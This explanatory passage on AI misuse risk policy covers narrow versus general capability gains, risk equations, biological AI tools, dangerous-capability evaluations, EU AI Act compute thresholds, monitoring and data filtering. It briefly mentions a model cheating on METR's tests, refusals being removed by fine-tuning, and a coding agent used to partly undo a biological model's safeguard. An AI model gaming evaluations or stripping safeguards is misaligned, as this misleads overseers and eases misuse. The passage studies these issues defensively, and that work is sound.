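General gains are also hard to withhold, because useful and harmful tasks draw on the same skills. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the think tank CSIS, gives examples from computer security. AI systems in a US government contest found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and wrote 11 patches. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Removing these skills from a model would hurt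 defenders too, and restricting access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, delays access for most of them.

A narrow gain affects few kinds of harm, and it increases risk only if it relieves a bottleneck. A better way to choose protein mixtures doesn't help someone without a laboratory. But narrow gains can take few resources and be made in private. The MegaSyn researchers redirected their program on their own server, and nobody outside the company would have known if they had kept quiet. Broad tests can miss such a change. If an evaluator averages scores across 20 fields, a 40-point rise in one field raises the average by only two points, and a rise in a field the tests leave out doesn't change it.

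### Ten steps

The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature. Suppose that a harmful project has ten steps, that an attacker must succeed at all of them, and that the steps are independent. If p₁ is the chance of success at step 1, p₂ at step 2 and so on, the overall chance is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

| Change | P before | P after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
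| All ten steps rise from 0.8 to 0.9 | 11% | 35% | 3.2 |
| Nine steps stay at 0.9, and the bottleneck rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.9% | 19% | 10 |
| The bottleneck stays at 0.05, and one other step rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| The bottleneck stays at 0.05, and the other nine steps rise from 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.9% | 4.6% | 2.4 |
| The nine steps rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and the bottleneck rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.9% | 46% | 24 |

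Perfecting a step that already succeeds with probability p multiplies the overall probability of success, P, by at most 1/p. That limit is a factor of about 1.1 for a step with p = 0.9 and 20 for a step with p = 0.05. An assessor who can estimate p can therefore estimate the most that a narrow gain at that step could increase P, even before anyone builds the tool that would provide it.

A general gain can't raise P above the chance of success at any step it leaves unchanged. In the fourth row, perfecting the other nine steps would still leave P at 5%. This is why better planning and writing have had less effect on work that depends on scarce materials than on work done entirely on a computer.

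The last row shows why testing the two gains separately can mislead. The general gain alone adds about 3 percentage points to P, and the narrow gain alone adds about 17. Together they add 44, more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

### When steps are not independent

The chances of success at each step of an attack can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the chance of success at each step, given success at the step before. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because an attacker who fails at any step fails altogether.

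Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack assumes that the steps are independent, which can underestimate the overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of all groups succeed at each step 95% of the time while the other half succeed 65% of the time. The average for every step is 80%, so multiplying the averages gives an overall chance of 11%. The true figure is 31%, because a group that is good at one step is usually good at the others.

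Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If they can try two independent methods with chances of success a and b, the step succeeds with probability a + b − ab. A narrow tool can therefore relieve a bottleneck by adding a new method, without improving the existing one. For example, adding a method with a 30% chance would raise a 5% bottleneck to about 34%, and P from 1.9% to 13%.

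A step can be a bottleneck because it uses a lot of resources, even if attackers nearly always succeed at it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts any step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. That definition suits phishing better, because automation in the 2024 trial saved labour but got no more clicks than the experts did. A calculation based only on the chance of a click would show no gain.

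### The attacker's starting point

Musheno argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it substantially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The relevant constraint depends on the attacker. He compares the harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder, and an attacker's money, skills and equipment to rungs already in place. AI adds some of the missing rungs. A state may need only one more, whereas a novice may still be far from the gate after AI has added several.

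In another invented example, a project needs knowledge, hands-on skill and materials. A novice's chances of having each are 10%, 5% and 20%, so the novice's overall chance of success is 0.1%. An expert's are 90%, 80% and 20%, for an overall chance of 14.4%. A general assistant that raises the chance of having the right knowledge to 90% makes the novice nine times as likely to succeed, but the novice's overall chance is still just 0.9%. The expert, who already has a 90% chance of having that knowledge, gains nothing. A specialised tool that raises the expert's chance of obtaining materials to 30% makes the expert 1.5 times as likely to succeed, which adds 7.2 percentage points to the expert's overall chance.

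Expressing uplift as a multiple would therefore make the assistant look more dangerous than the tool. Whether it is more dangerous depends on how many novices and experts attempt the project. With 1,000 novices and ten experts, the assistant would add eight successes on average, and the tool would add 0.7.

### Frequent fraud and rare mass harm

Murray and colleagues estimate the harm expected in a year as

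risk = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

The equation makes it possible to compare very different crimes. The figures below are again invented.

| | Online fraud | Attack with mass casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10,000 | 2 |
| Attempts per actor each year | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harm per success | $1,000 | $50 billion |
| Expected harm each year | $10 million | $100 million |

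A general gain that triples the fraudsters' success rate adds $20 million a year. It also adds 20,000 victims a year, so investigators have a good chance of noticing it. Lower costs could add much more, because each fraudster could then afford more attempts.

A narrow gain that multiplies the success rate of the mass-casualty attack by ten adds $900 million a year in expected harm, yet it could easily go unnoticed. Successful attacks would go from about one in 500 years to one in 50. There would still be an 82% chance of no successful attack in ten years, so a decade without one would be little evidence of whether the gain was real.

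Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the scarcity of data on harm from AI makes such models hard to check. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the past rate could have been. But that limit is loose, since thirty years without an attack would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of nearly one every ten years. The limit also doesn't apply to a future in which attackers have better tools.

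A certain loss of $100 million a year has the same expected harm as a one-in-500 chance each year of losing $50 billion. Many people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe, since a society can absorb steady losses more easily than a sudden collapse. The expected-harm equation is therefore more useful for seeing what AI has changed than for comparing fraud with mass murder.

### What experts estimated for cyberattacks

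Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the equation to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They compared a world in which attackers got no real benefit from AI with one in which they had full access to the best models of late 2025. Nine security experts gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, then revised them after discussion. The estimates for the other attacks came from language models simulating experts.

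AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, though their importance varied between scenarios. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse, which is some evidence against assuming that general gains mainly help novices.

The risk estimates are weak. Where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans sometimes predicted an increase in total harm more than ten times as large. They disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which have no natural upper limit. The researchers had no benchmark for skill at deceiving people, so they used scores in hacking tests for those estimates too. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their method is more useful for finding where experts disagree, because each expert has to give a number for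 each factor.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The best-known argument for separating broad AI systems from specialised ones comes from biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models mainly widen access to existing capabilities, while design tools mainly increase the worst harm that anyone could cause. Together, they could enable more people to cause more severe harm than is possible now.

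Language models could widen access by explaining specialist knowledge, helping with plans, working out why an experiment failed and eventually directing robots. Sandbrink points out that scientists in past weapons programmes sometimes had relevant degrees but still lacked particular knowledge or could not get a published method to work. He also expects AI to help with some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. A model can describe an undocumented adjustment to a method or combine knowledge from several specialisms, but it can't give someone the muscle memory to handle a pipette. Hong and colleagues' trial fits this view fairly well, since AI models helped novices with some intermediate steps but did not clearly help them finish the work.

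Access can also grow because people believe AI has made a project easier. More of them may then try it, which increases the number of actors in the risk equation even if the chance of success stays the same.

Design tools could increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts create agents worse than those found in nature. Sandbrink also thought these tools might make biological weapons more attractive to states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. More predictable weapons would remove some of that deterrent.

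Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative. He cited an exercise in which students used chatbots to gather worrying information in an hour, but noted that no comparison group had tried the same task with a search engine. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that general models already increase the danger. They want benchmarks that test whether a model can guide a user through the elements essential to success. These would be more informative than general biology scores because they would show which steps the model affects.

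Some evidence now suggests that specialised models can raise the ceiling on what experts can do, though it doesn't concern weapons. Musheno describes work by King and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used fine-tuned models to generate thousands of complete candidate genomes, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 working viruses. Experts had to fine-tune the models, filter the designs and screen them in a laboratory, so a novice with the same models would have lacked most of what made the project succeed.

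### Ranking biological tools by risk

If specialised tools can raise the ceiling, risk assessors have to choose which ones to examine in depth, because there are too many to cover them all. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

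In 2025, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index, which ranks leading AI-enabled biological tools by their potential for misuse. Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the researchers divided the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and chose 57 advanced ones to assess. They scored each tool on the abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

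RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results. The other 29 tools needed no immediate action.

| Class | Tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | high concern |
| Amber | 15 | further assessment, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | no immediate action |

According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the red tools are open source, so their developers can't recall them. Many biological tools need only modest computing power and openly available data, so a government that monitors only the largest AI training runs would miss them.

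The index helps set priorities but does not measure risk as the equation defines it. It rates how capable and available a tool is, but a red tool adds little danger if attackers lack the materials or laboratory skill to use it. An amber tool could matter more if it gave them something they lacked. The red class also has no probability assigned to it, so nobody can compare the risk from 13 red tools with that from, for example, a more capable general model.

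A ranking also goes out of date quickly. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. It is building an observatory to track new tools continuously, with public summaries and more detailed results for governments, and plans a calculator for developers to assess their own tools. More fundamentally, Zakaria points out that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them. A tool's risk changes when someone connects it to a general model that can plan, or puts it inside an agent that repeats and improves designs automatically. The tool could therefore change class without being modified.

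### General agents and narrow tools

Coscientist combined a general planner with a narrow tool in 2023, and the tool was useful only because the planner was good enough. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that many enhancements become effective only when the underlying model is large enough. A general gain can therefore allow a model to use a tool that it could not use before.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, using agents built on seven leading models. One task was to choose the right biological tool. Many models scored about 80% when a question named a function, such as designing a protein, but all of them did worse when they had to work out the function from a realistic scenario. The other task was to operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses escape immunity and one that designs proteins.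 The agents could do this, but most could not do it consistently.

When the agents failed, it was often because they handled data poorly or made mistakes when working unaided. Extra biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. METR's phishing agent and OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss had similar failures, which had little to do with the hazardous subject. General progress in agents would therefore probably make these biological tools easier to use, even if nobody trained a model in biology. However, the agents were tested only on simple computer tasks and did not have to produce anything physical. Closed models also often refused requests, or their filters blocked them, so the scores do not measure ability alone.

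In April 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black replied directly to Sandbrink in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. They argue that the division between widening access and raising the ceiling is blurring because agents can act on biological tools in three ways.

- Use: an agent can operate a tool for a novice, which widens access, or help an expert to test many more designs, which may raise the ceiling.
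- Modification: an agent can help someone to remove a tool's safeguards.
- Creation: an agent can help to build new tools, including ones made for harm.

To demonstrate the risk from modification, a researcher with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly undo a safeguard in an openly available biological model. The researcher and two colleagues judge the danger from this result to be low because better public models already existed. The result shows that specialist knowledge of biology is no longer necessary for some changes that once seemed to require it. It does not show that anyone could make them, because the researcher was an experienced AI engineer.

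Righetti and colleagues are less sure about tool creation, because a lack of good data may limit it more than programming does. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost only $50,000 today. The database of protein structures it was trained on took decades to build and cost about $12 billion. Better coding agents could greatly speed up the development of a harmful tool if it needed only public data, but would hardly help if it needed new data on that scale.

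*The AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, agrees that coding agents have opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, goes further than Sandbrink. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) suggests that general systems could themselves raise the ceiling of harm by finding patterns in biological data or combining several tools. It also warns that agents may approximate a restricted tool from published papers or bypass its built-in safeguards. The forum bases these preliminary concerns on conversations with experts and does not estimate how likely they are.

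### Breadth, access and the ceiling

Some confusion comes from treating three distinctions as one. Davidson and colleagues classify gains as general or narrow. Sandbrink classifies systems as language models or design tools, and their effects as widening access or raising the ceiling of harm. General gains often widen access and narrow gains often raise the ceiling, but each kind sometimes has the other effect.

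| | Wider access | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| General gain | automated research and writing for phishing | Mythos Preview's exploits for unknown flaws |
| Narrow gain | running a chemistry robot through plain English | complete bacteriophage genomes from fine-tuned models |

Mythos Preview is the clearest exception to the usual pattern, in which general improvements only spread existing skills. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements, yet it found flaws that experts had missed. Assessors who expected only the spread of existing skills would have looked for the wrong danger.

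### The case for a scale

These examples support treating breadth as a matter of degree, because there is no obvious point between a calculator and better error correction at which a narrow gain becomes general.

A scale also makes it possible to measure breadth. Suppose that an evaluator tests a model in several equally important fields and records an improvement g in each. One simple measure of the number of fields that share in the gain is

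B = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

If a model improves by 10 points in each of four fields, B is 4. If it improves by 30 points in one field and by 4, 3 and 3 points in the others, B is 1.7, although the total improvement is the same. Mythos Preview resembles the second case. It improved in general but most at writing exploits, so calling its gains simply general or narrow would leave out part of the pattern.

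This measure of breadth depends on which fields the evaluator tests and how finely they divide them. Ten separate biology tests, for example, would make a gain in biology look broad. The measure also gives a gain in poetry the same weight as a gain in virology. Evaluators therefore also need to judge how hazardous a gain is, and above all which bottleneck it eases. A narrow gain that eases a bottleneck deserves more attention than a broad gain that eases none.

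### The case for two categories

Separating general from narrow gains helps developers, regulators and laboratories know who should test a system and what they can control. The answers differ sharply between a leading language model and a specialised tool.

*Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that a handful of companies produce the most advanced language models, while many research groups in different countries produce biological tools, so voluntary self-regulation is less likely to work for those tools. Computing power is a reasonable first sign of a language model's ability, but may be a poor guide to how dangerous a biological tool is. The usual test for a chatbot, trying to get harmful advice out of it, is also poorly suited to a program that outputs protein sequences. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience likewise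 expects biological tools to need different measures from general models.

Categories are also easier to apply than a numerical score for breadth. An official can ask whether a tool works only on biological data and get an answer that most experts would accept. Agreeing that a tool has a breadth score of 1.7 would be much harder, and a developer could choose the tests that gave the most convenient score.

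The two positions are compatible if categories determine who is responsible for a system and a scale describes how a particular change has affected it. But categories alone are not enough for a combination such as Coscientist, because testing GPT-4 and the robot separately could not have measured what they can do together. For the same reason, the forum recommends evaluating agents and biological tools together. Under a strict division, it is unclear who would do this, because the developers of the model and the tool may not know what other systems people will connect to theirs.

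## Testing and rules for models that can be modified

When evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, they measure its best performance with the methods they tried. Someone else may write better prompts, add a tool or train the model further. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. If the best of five methods scores 40%, the best possible method scores at least 40% and may score much more.

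This reasoning holds only if the test is sound. A model that has already seen the answers, or that cheats as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, can score above its real ability. The bound also applies to the score, not the harm, because a model that scores high on a step that was never a bottleneck adds little danger.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that evaluators use the best enhancements available, which narrows the gap between the measured score and what the model can do today. They also suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches the capability judged dangerous. The buffer allows for enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

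### What companies report about their tests

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Companies can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computing power while the model runs. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolding ordinary users are likely to give it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

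*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) includes a table comparing what eight developers had reported by November 2025. Three of the developers described their methods. In the version below, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
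|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts or computing | hacking, weapons, alignment | hacking (12 attempts), AI research | hacking (10 to 50 attempts), AI research, deception |
| Scaffolding | hacking | yes, tests not specified | hacking, AI research, deception |
| Tools | hacking, weapons | hacking | hacking |
| Improved prompts | weapons | yes, tests not specified | hacking, weapons |
| Version without refusals | weapons | yes, tests not specified | none listed |

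The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those companies may have done such work without publishing it. All eight models date from 2025, so the table may not reflect what the companies do now.

None of the entries clearly describes a version trained to be as capable as possible in one hazardous field. OpenAI reported custom post-training for GPT-5 but did not say which tests used it.

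A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risk when they don't test versions trained for a specific dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was little public evidence that it did so consistently. Its fine-tuning of gpt-oss is a clear example, but it covers only one open-weight release. A commenter who helped to start testing for dangerous capabilities in 2022 recalled that everyone then expected it to include fine-tuning eventually. Another reader objected that the most capable version doesn't exist when a company releases a model, because people go on building better scaffolds. The reply was that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

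Cost is a reasonable defence, mainly because specialist data and staff time are harder to get than computing power. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, which for GPT-4 would mean less than about $500,000. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of over $200,000 for one collection of documents and test questions on hazardous subjects. A company that released six models a year and trained a special version of each in three fields would have to staff 18 such projects.

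Cost is therefore a fair reason not to repeat the exercise for every small update, but it doesn't justify skipping the exercise altogether, because a company can collect the data once and reuse it on each new generation of models. The case for the exercise is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through the developer's own service, if it offers one, and the developer can monitor their use.

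### How large a safety buffer should be

Davidson and colleagues give Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of a buffer. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated the model as having reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. With 20 tasks, a model could reach the threshold by succeeding in 10% of its attempts on ten tasks and failing every attempt on the other ten, which is an average success rate of 5%.

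Such a low bar makes sense because small improvements can turn occasional success into frequent success. Someone who can retry a task with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Slightly better reliability on each step of a long task can also make completing the whole task much more likely.

It is also harder to test whether a model meets a low bar. A model with a 10% success rate will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, so an evaluator who stops at ten may wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. The evaluator needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which is expensive if each attempt lasts hours.

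Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. The company rewrote the policy again in February 2026 to center on published risk reports.

The compute-equivalent gain offers one way to choose the size of a buffer. Suppose that a score of 60% would be dangerous, and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. An enhancement with a CEG of 20 would then add

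10 × log₁₀(20) ≈ 13 points

so protective measures should start at 47%. If two such enhancements combined perfectly, their joint CEG would be 400, they would add 26 points, and the measures should start at 34%. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined enhancements bring diminishing returns, which would make 34% too cautious. They point out that nobody knows whether there is a ceiling on the total gain, and say that an estimate of one would help policymakers.

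This kind of buffer suits general gains, which tend to raise test scores together. It works badly for a new tool such as Coscientist's robot, because no test of GPT-4 alone could have measured the robot's effect.

The Code requires a safety margin but leaves each company to choose and justify its size. The margin has to allow for improvements made after testing, tests that didn't elicit the model's full capabilities, and people getting around safeguards. If the margin is too wide, a company restricts a model that isn't dangerous. OpenAI accepted that possibility when it classed ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

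### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Under the Code, companies run quick tests at trigger points they define in advance, since full assessments after every change would be impractical. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more compute per answer, or a new ability to act, such as access to a tool. If the quick tests or incident reports raise concerns, the company broadens the assessment. It must also complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its safety case.

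The Code lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, if three conditions are met.

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference in tools, safeguards or other features that could materially increase the risk.

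These conditions would also serve as a general rule for modified models. The benchmarks would detect most general gains, and the other two conditions would detect changes that do not affect benchmark scores. For example, connecting GPT-4 to a laboratory robot would not have changed its score on a written test, but it created a new way to cause harm. Removing a model's refusals changes its safeguards. A new prompt that makes answers shorter would normally meet all three conditions and need no further work.

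If a company compared each version only with the one before, small gains could still accumulate unnoticed, as they can across successive open-weight releases. The Code mostly avoids this by requiring the older model to have completed a full assessment. It makes an exception for models that were on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided there are no other reasons to doubt their safety.

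### The EU's one-third test

Duties under the AI Act fall on a model's "provider", who is usually its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider.

In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer of a model with systemic risk must therefore keep assessing it through every later round of fine-tuning or RL, however little compute the round uses.

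An outsider becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses training compute:

compute used for the modification / compute used for the original model > 1/3

Outsiders often don't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, in which case they use a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The first figure is based on the Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced.

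An outsider who exceeds the compute threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. It made the threshold relative because training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat people who modify large and small models differently.

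Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed are far below a third. The table also includes a fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues, who took a model trained on 550 billion tokens and trained it further on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology.

| Modification | Share of original training compute | How many times larger it would have to be to reach one third |
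|---|---|---|
| Minerva (fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers) | about 10% | 3 |
| InstructGPT | about 0.31% | 110 |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | 330 |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | about 0.06% | 600 |
| New prompts, scaffolding or a robot | none | no amount would reach it |

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a closer case. A third of the compute used to train the larger model would be 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $3 million at $4.50 per chip-hour. OpenAI imagined an adversary with a seven-figure budget, who could have used either more or less compute than that.

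The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this is deliberate. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the high threshold supports developers who build on existing models. In the guidelines, the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It expects more to meet it as people use more compute to modify models, and says that its approach may change. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it could impose fines.

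### Changes that a compute test would miss

The one-third test would miss most of the dangerous changes described in this reference. METR's phishing agent and Coscientist involved no extra training. Removing a model's refusals and fine-tuning it in one hazardous field both take little compute. The test could also catch a harmless change. A company that used 40% of the original compute to teach a model Norwegian would become its provider, even though the risk might hardly differ.

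A relative threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If that model was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, an outsider could modify it using up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below one third of the original compute. That is more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model is among the most advanced.

The wording leaves some room for a stricter reading. A modification that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk would seem to be the "significant change" the guidelines describe, and the guidelines call the one-third figure only indicative. The FAQ also says that each case needs its own assessment. But it ties provider status specifically to the one-third figure, so someone making a small change has little reason to expect the duties to apply.

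The Code closes part of this gap by requiring the original developer to anticipate changes that take few resources. Companies that sign it must test with fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools that match what misusers could use. Their safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them through fine-tuning, to a degree that depends on how the company releases the model. This division of responsibility is sensible because a developer can examine a whole class of modifications once, while regulators could never find every person who makes one. It is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because their developers can't prevent the changes they foresee.

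The Code's reach is also limited. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers of the most advanced models. Many specialised biological tools would probably fall outside it because they are not general-purpose models. Much of the danger from narrow capabilities would then be left to other controls, such as screening at cloud laboratories.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also relies on compute. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and RL. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The total therefore includes the heavy RL runs used to train recent models, but adding tools or scaffolding doesn't increase it.

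### Monitoring and staged access for general agents

A developer can't remove a general agent's harmful skills without also losing useful ones, but it can control who uses the agent and look for signs of misuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor a model's inputs and outputs, then restrict its features or how often people can use it when they see a risky enhancement. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who does this well may need less exhaustive tests and a smaller safety buffer.

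Usage limits counter the easiest enhancement, which is trying a task again. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success, and ten give 18%. An attacker can get around usage limits by opening more accounts, so the limits work only if the company can also tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

The best evidence that monitoring works comes from misuse that companies have caught, such as the espionage group's use of Claude Code. These cases show that monitoring can find serious misuse, but not how much goes undetected. The espionage group had broken into some networks before Anthropic stopped it.

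False alarms make monitoring harder when misuse is rare. In a hypothetical case where 100 of a million accounts are malicious, a monitor that flags 95% of those and 1% of the honest ones would flag 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be malicious, so staff would have to investigate before suspending anyone. General agents face this difficulty because so much harmful use resembles ordinary work.

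Staged access means giving a model to a few vetted users before everyone else. The Code lists it as an example of a safety measure, along with delaying the release of a model's weights. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with the most advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. The main benefit is that defenders have time to repair vulnerabilities before attackers get the same tool. By some estimates, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so the advantage would last roughly that long. No study has compared a staged release with an immediate one, so the evidence that staged access reduces harm is still indirect.

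### Restricted access to specialised versions

When post-training increases a dangerous capability in only one field, the developer can often keep the dangerous version separate from the one it releases, as OpenAI did with its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. A company can also offer a specialised model only to approved laboratories and give ordinary users a version without the extra training. This affects legitimate users less than restricting a general agent would, because few people outside the field need the specialised version.

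Restricting access to a specialised model works only while the model is hard to rebuild. If outsiders can get the ordinary model and suitable data, they may be able to reproduce the training for a small fraction of the original cost. Restriction also fails if someone steals the model. Under the Code, companies are therefore expected to encrypt the parameters of unreleased models, keep a register of every copy and limit the number of staff with access. Restriction comes too late for many biological tools, which are already open source.

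O'Brien and colleagues suggest another form of restricted access for closed models. A company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for trusted users, such as scientists. The proposal depends on their experiments, in which models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge after heavy fine-tuning but could use information provided in their context.

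### Filtering the training data of open-weight models

Neither monitoring nor restricted access works once anyone can download a model. Developers have tried to protect models by training them to refuse harmful requests or suppress hazardous knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can undo this training with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. The study tested whether a model that had never learned the hazardous material would be harder to misuse.

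Their filter first used a simple program to flag documents containing at least two words from a list of terms linked to hazardous biology, which were about 8% of the pre-training documents. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, then removed the flagged documents it classified as hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every flagged document.

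The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. To measure hazardous knowledge safely, they used questions on related but harmless biology. The usual multiple-choice version of this test was easy to game, since picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model did not see the choices side by side.

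On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology far better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

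The attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $150, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run it could run a longer one. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. Nobody has measured how much data it takes to fully restore the missing knowledge, so we don't know whether the need for data would stop a well-funded group.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the removed information if a tool supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. A search engine could supply such passages, much as the robot manual did for Coscientist. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned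 the model and supplied the passage. They note that a person could also use the search engine directly, so in these cases the model may add little.

Filtering also seems to work against only some kinds of danger. Precise facts about a pathogen come from a small set of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Filtering has been less successful at stopping models from producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour does not depend on precise knowledge. Skill at writing exploits would also be hard to filter out because it is so close to ordinary programming.

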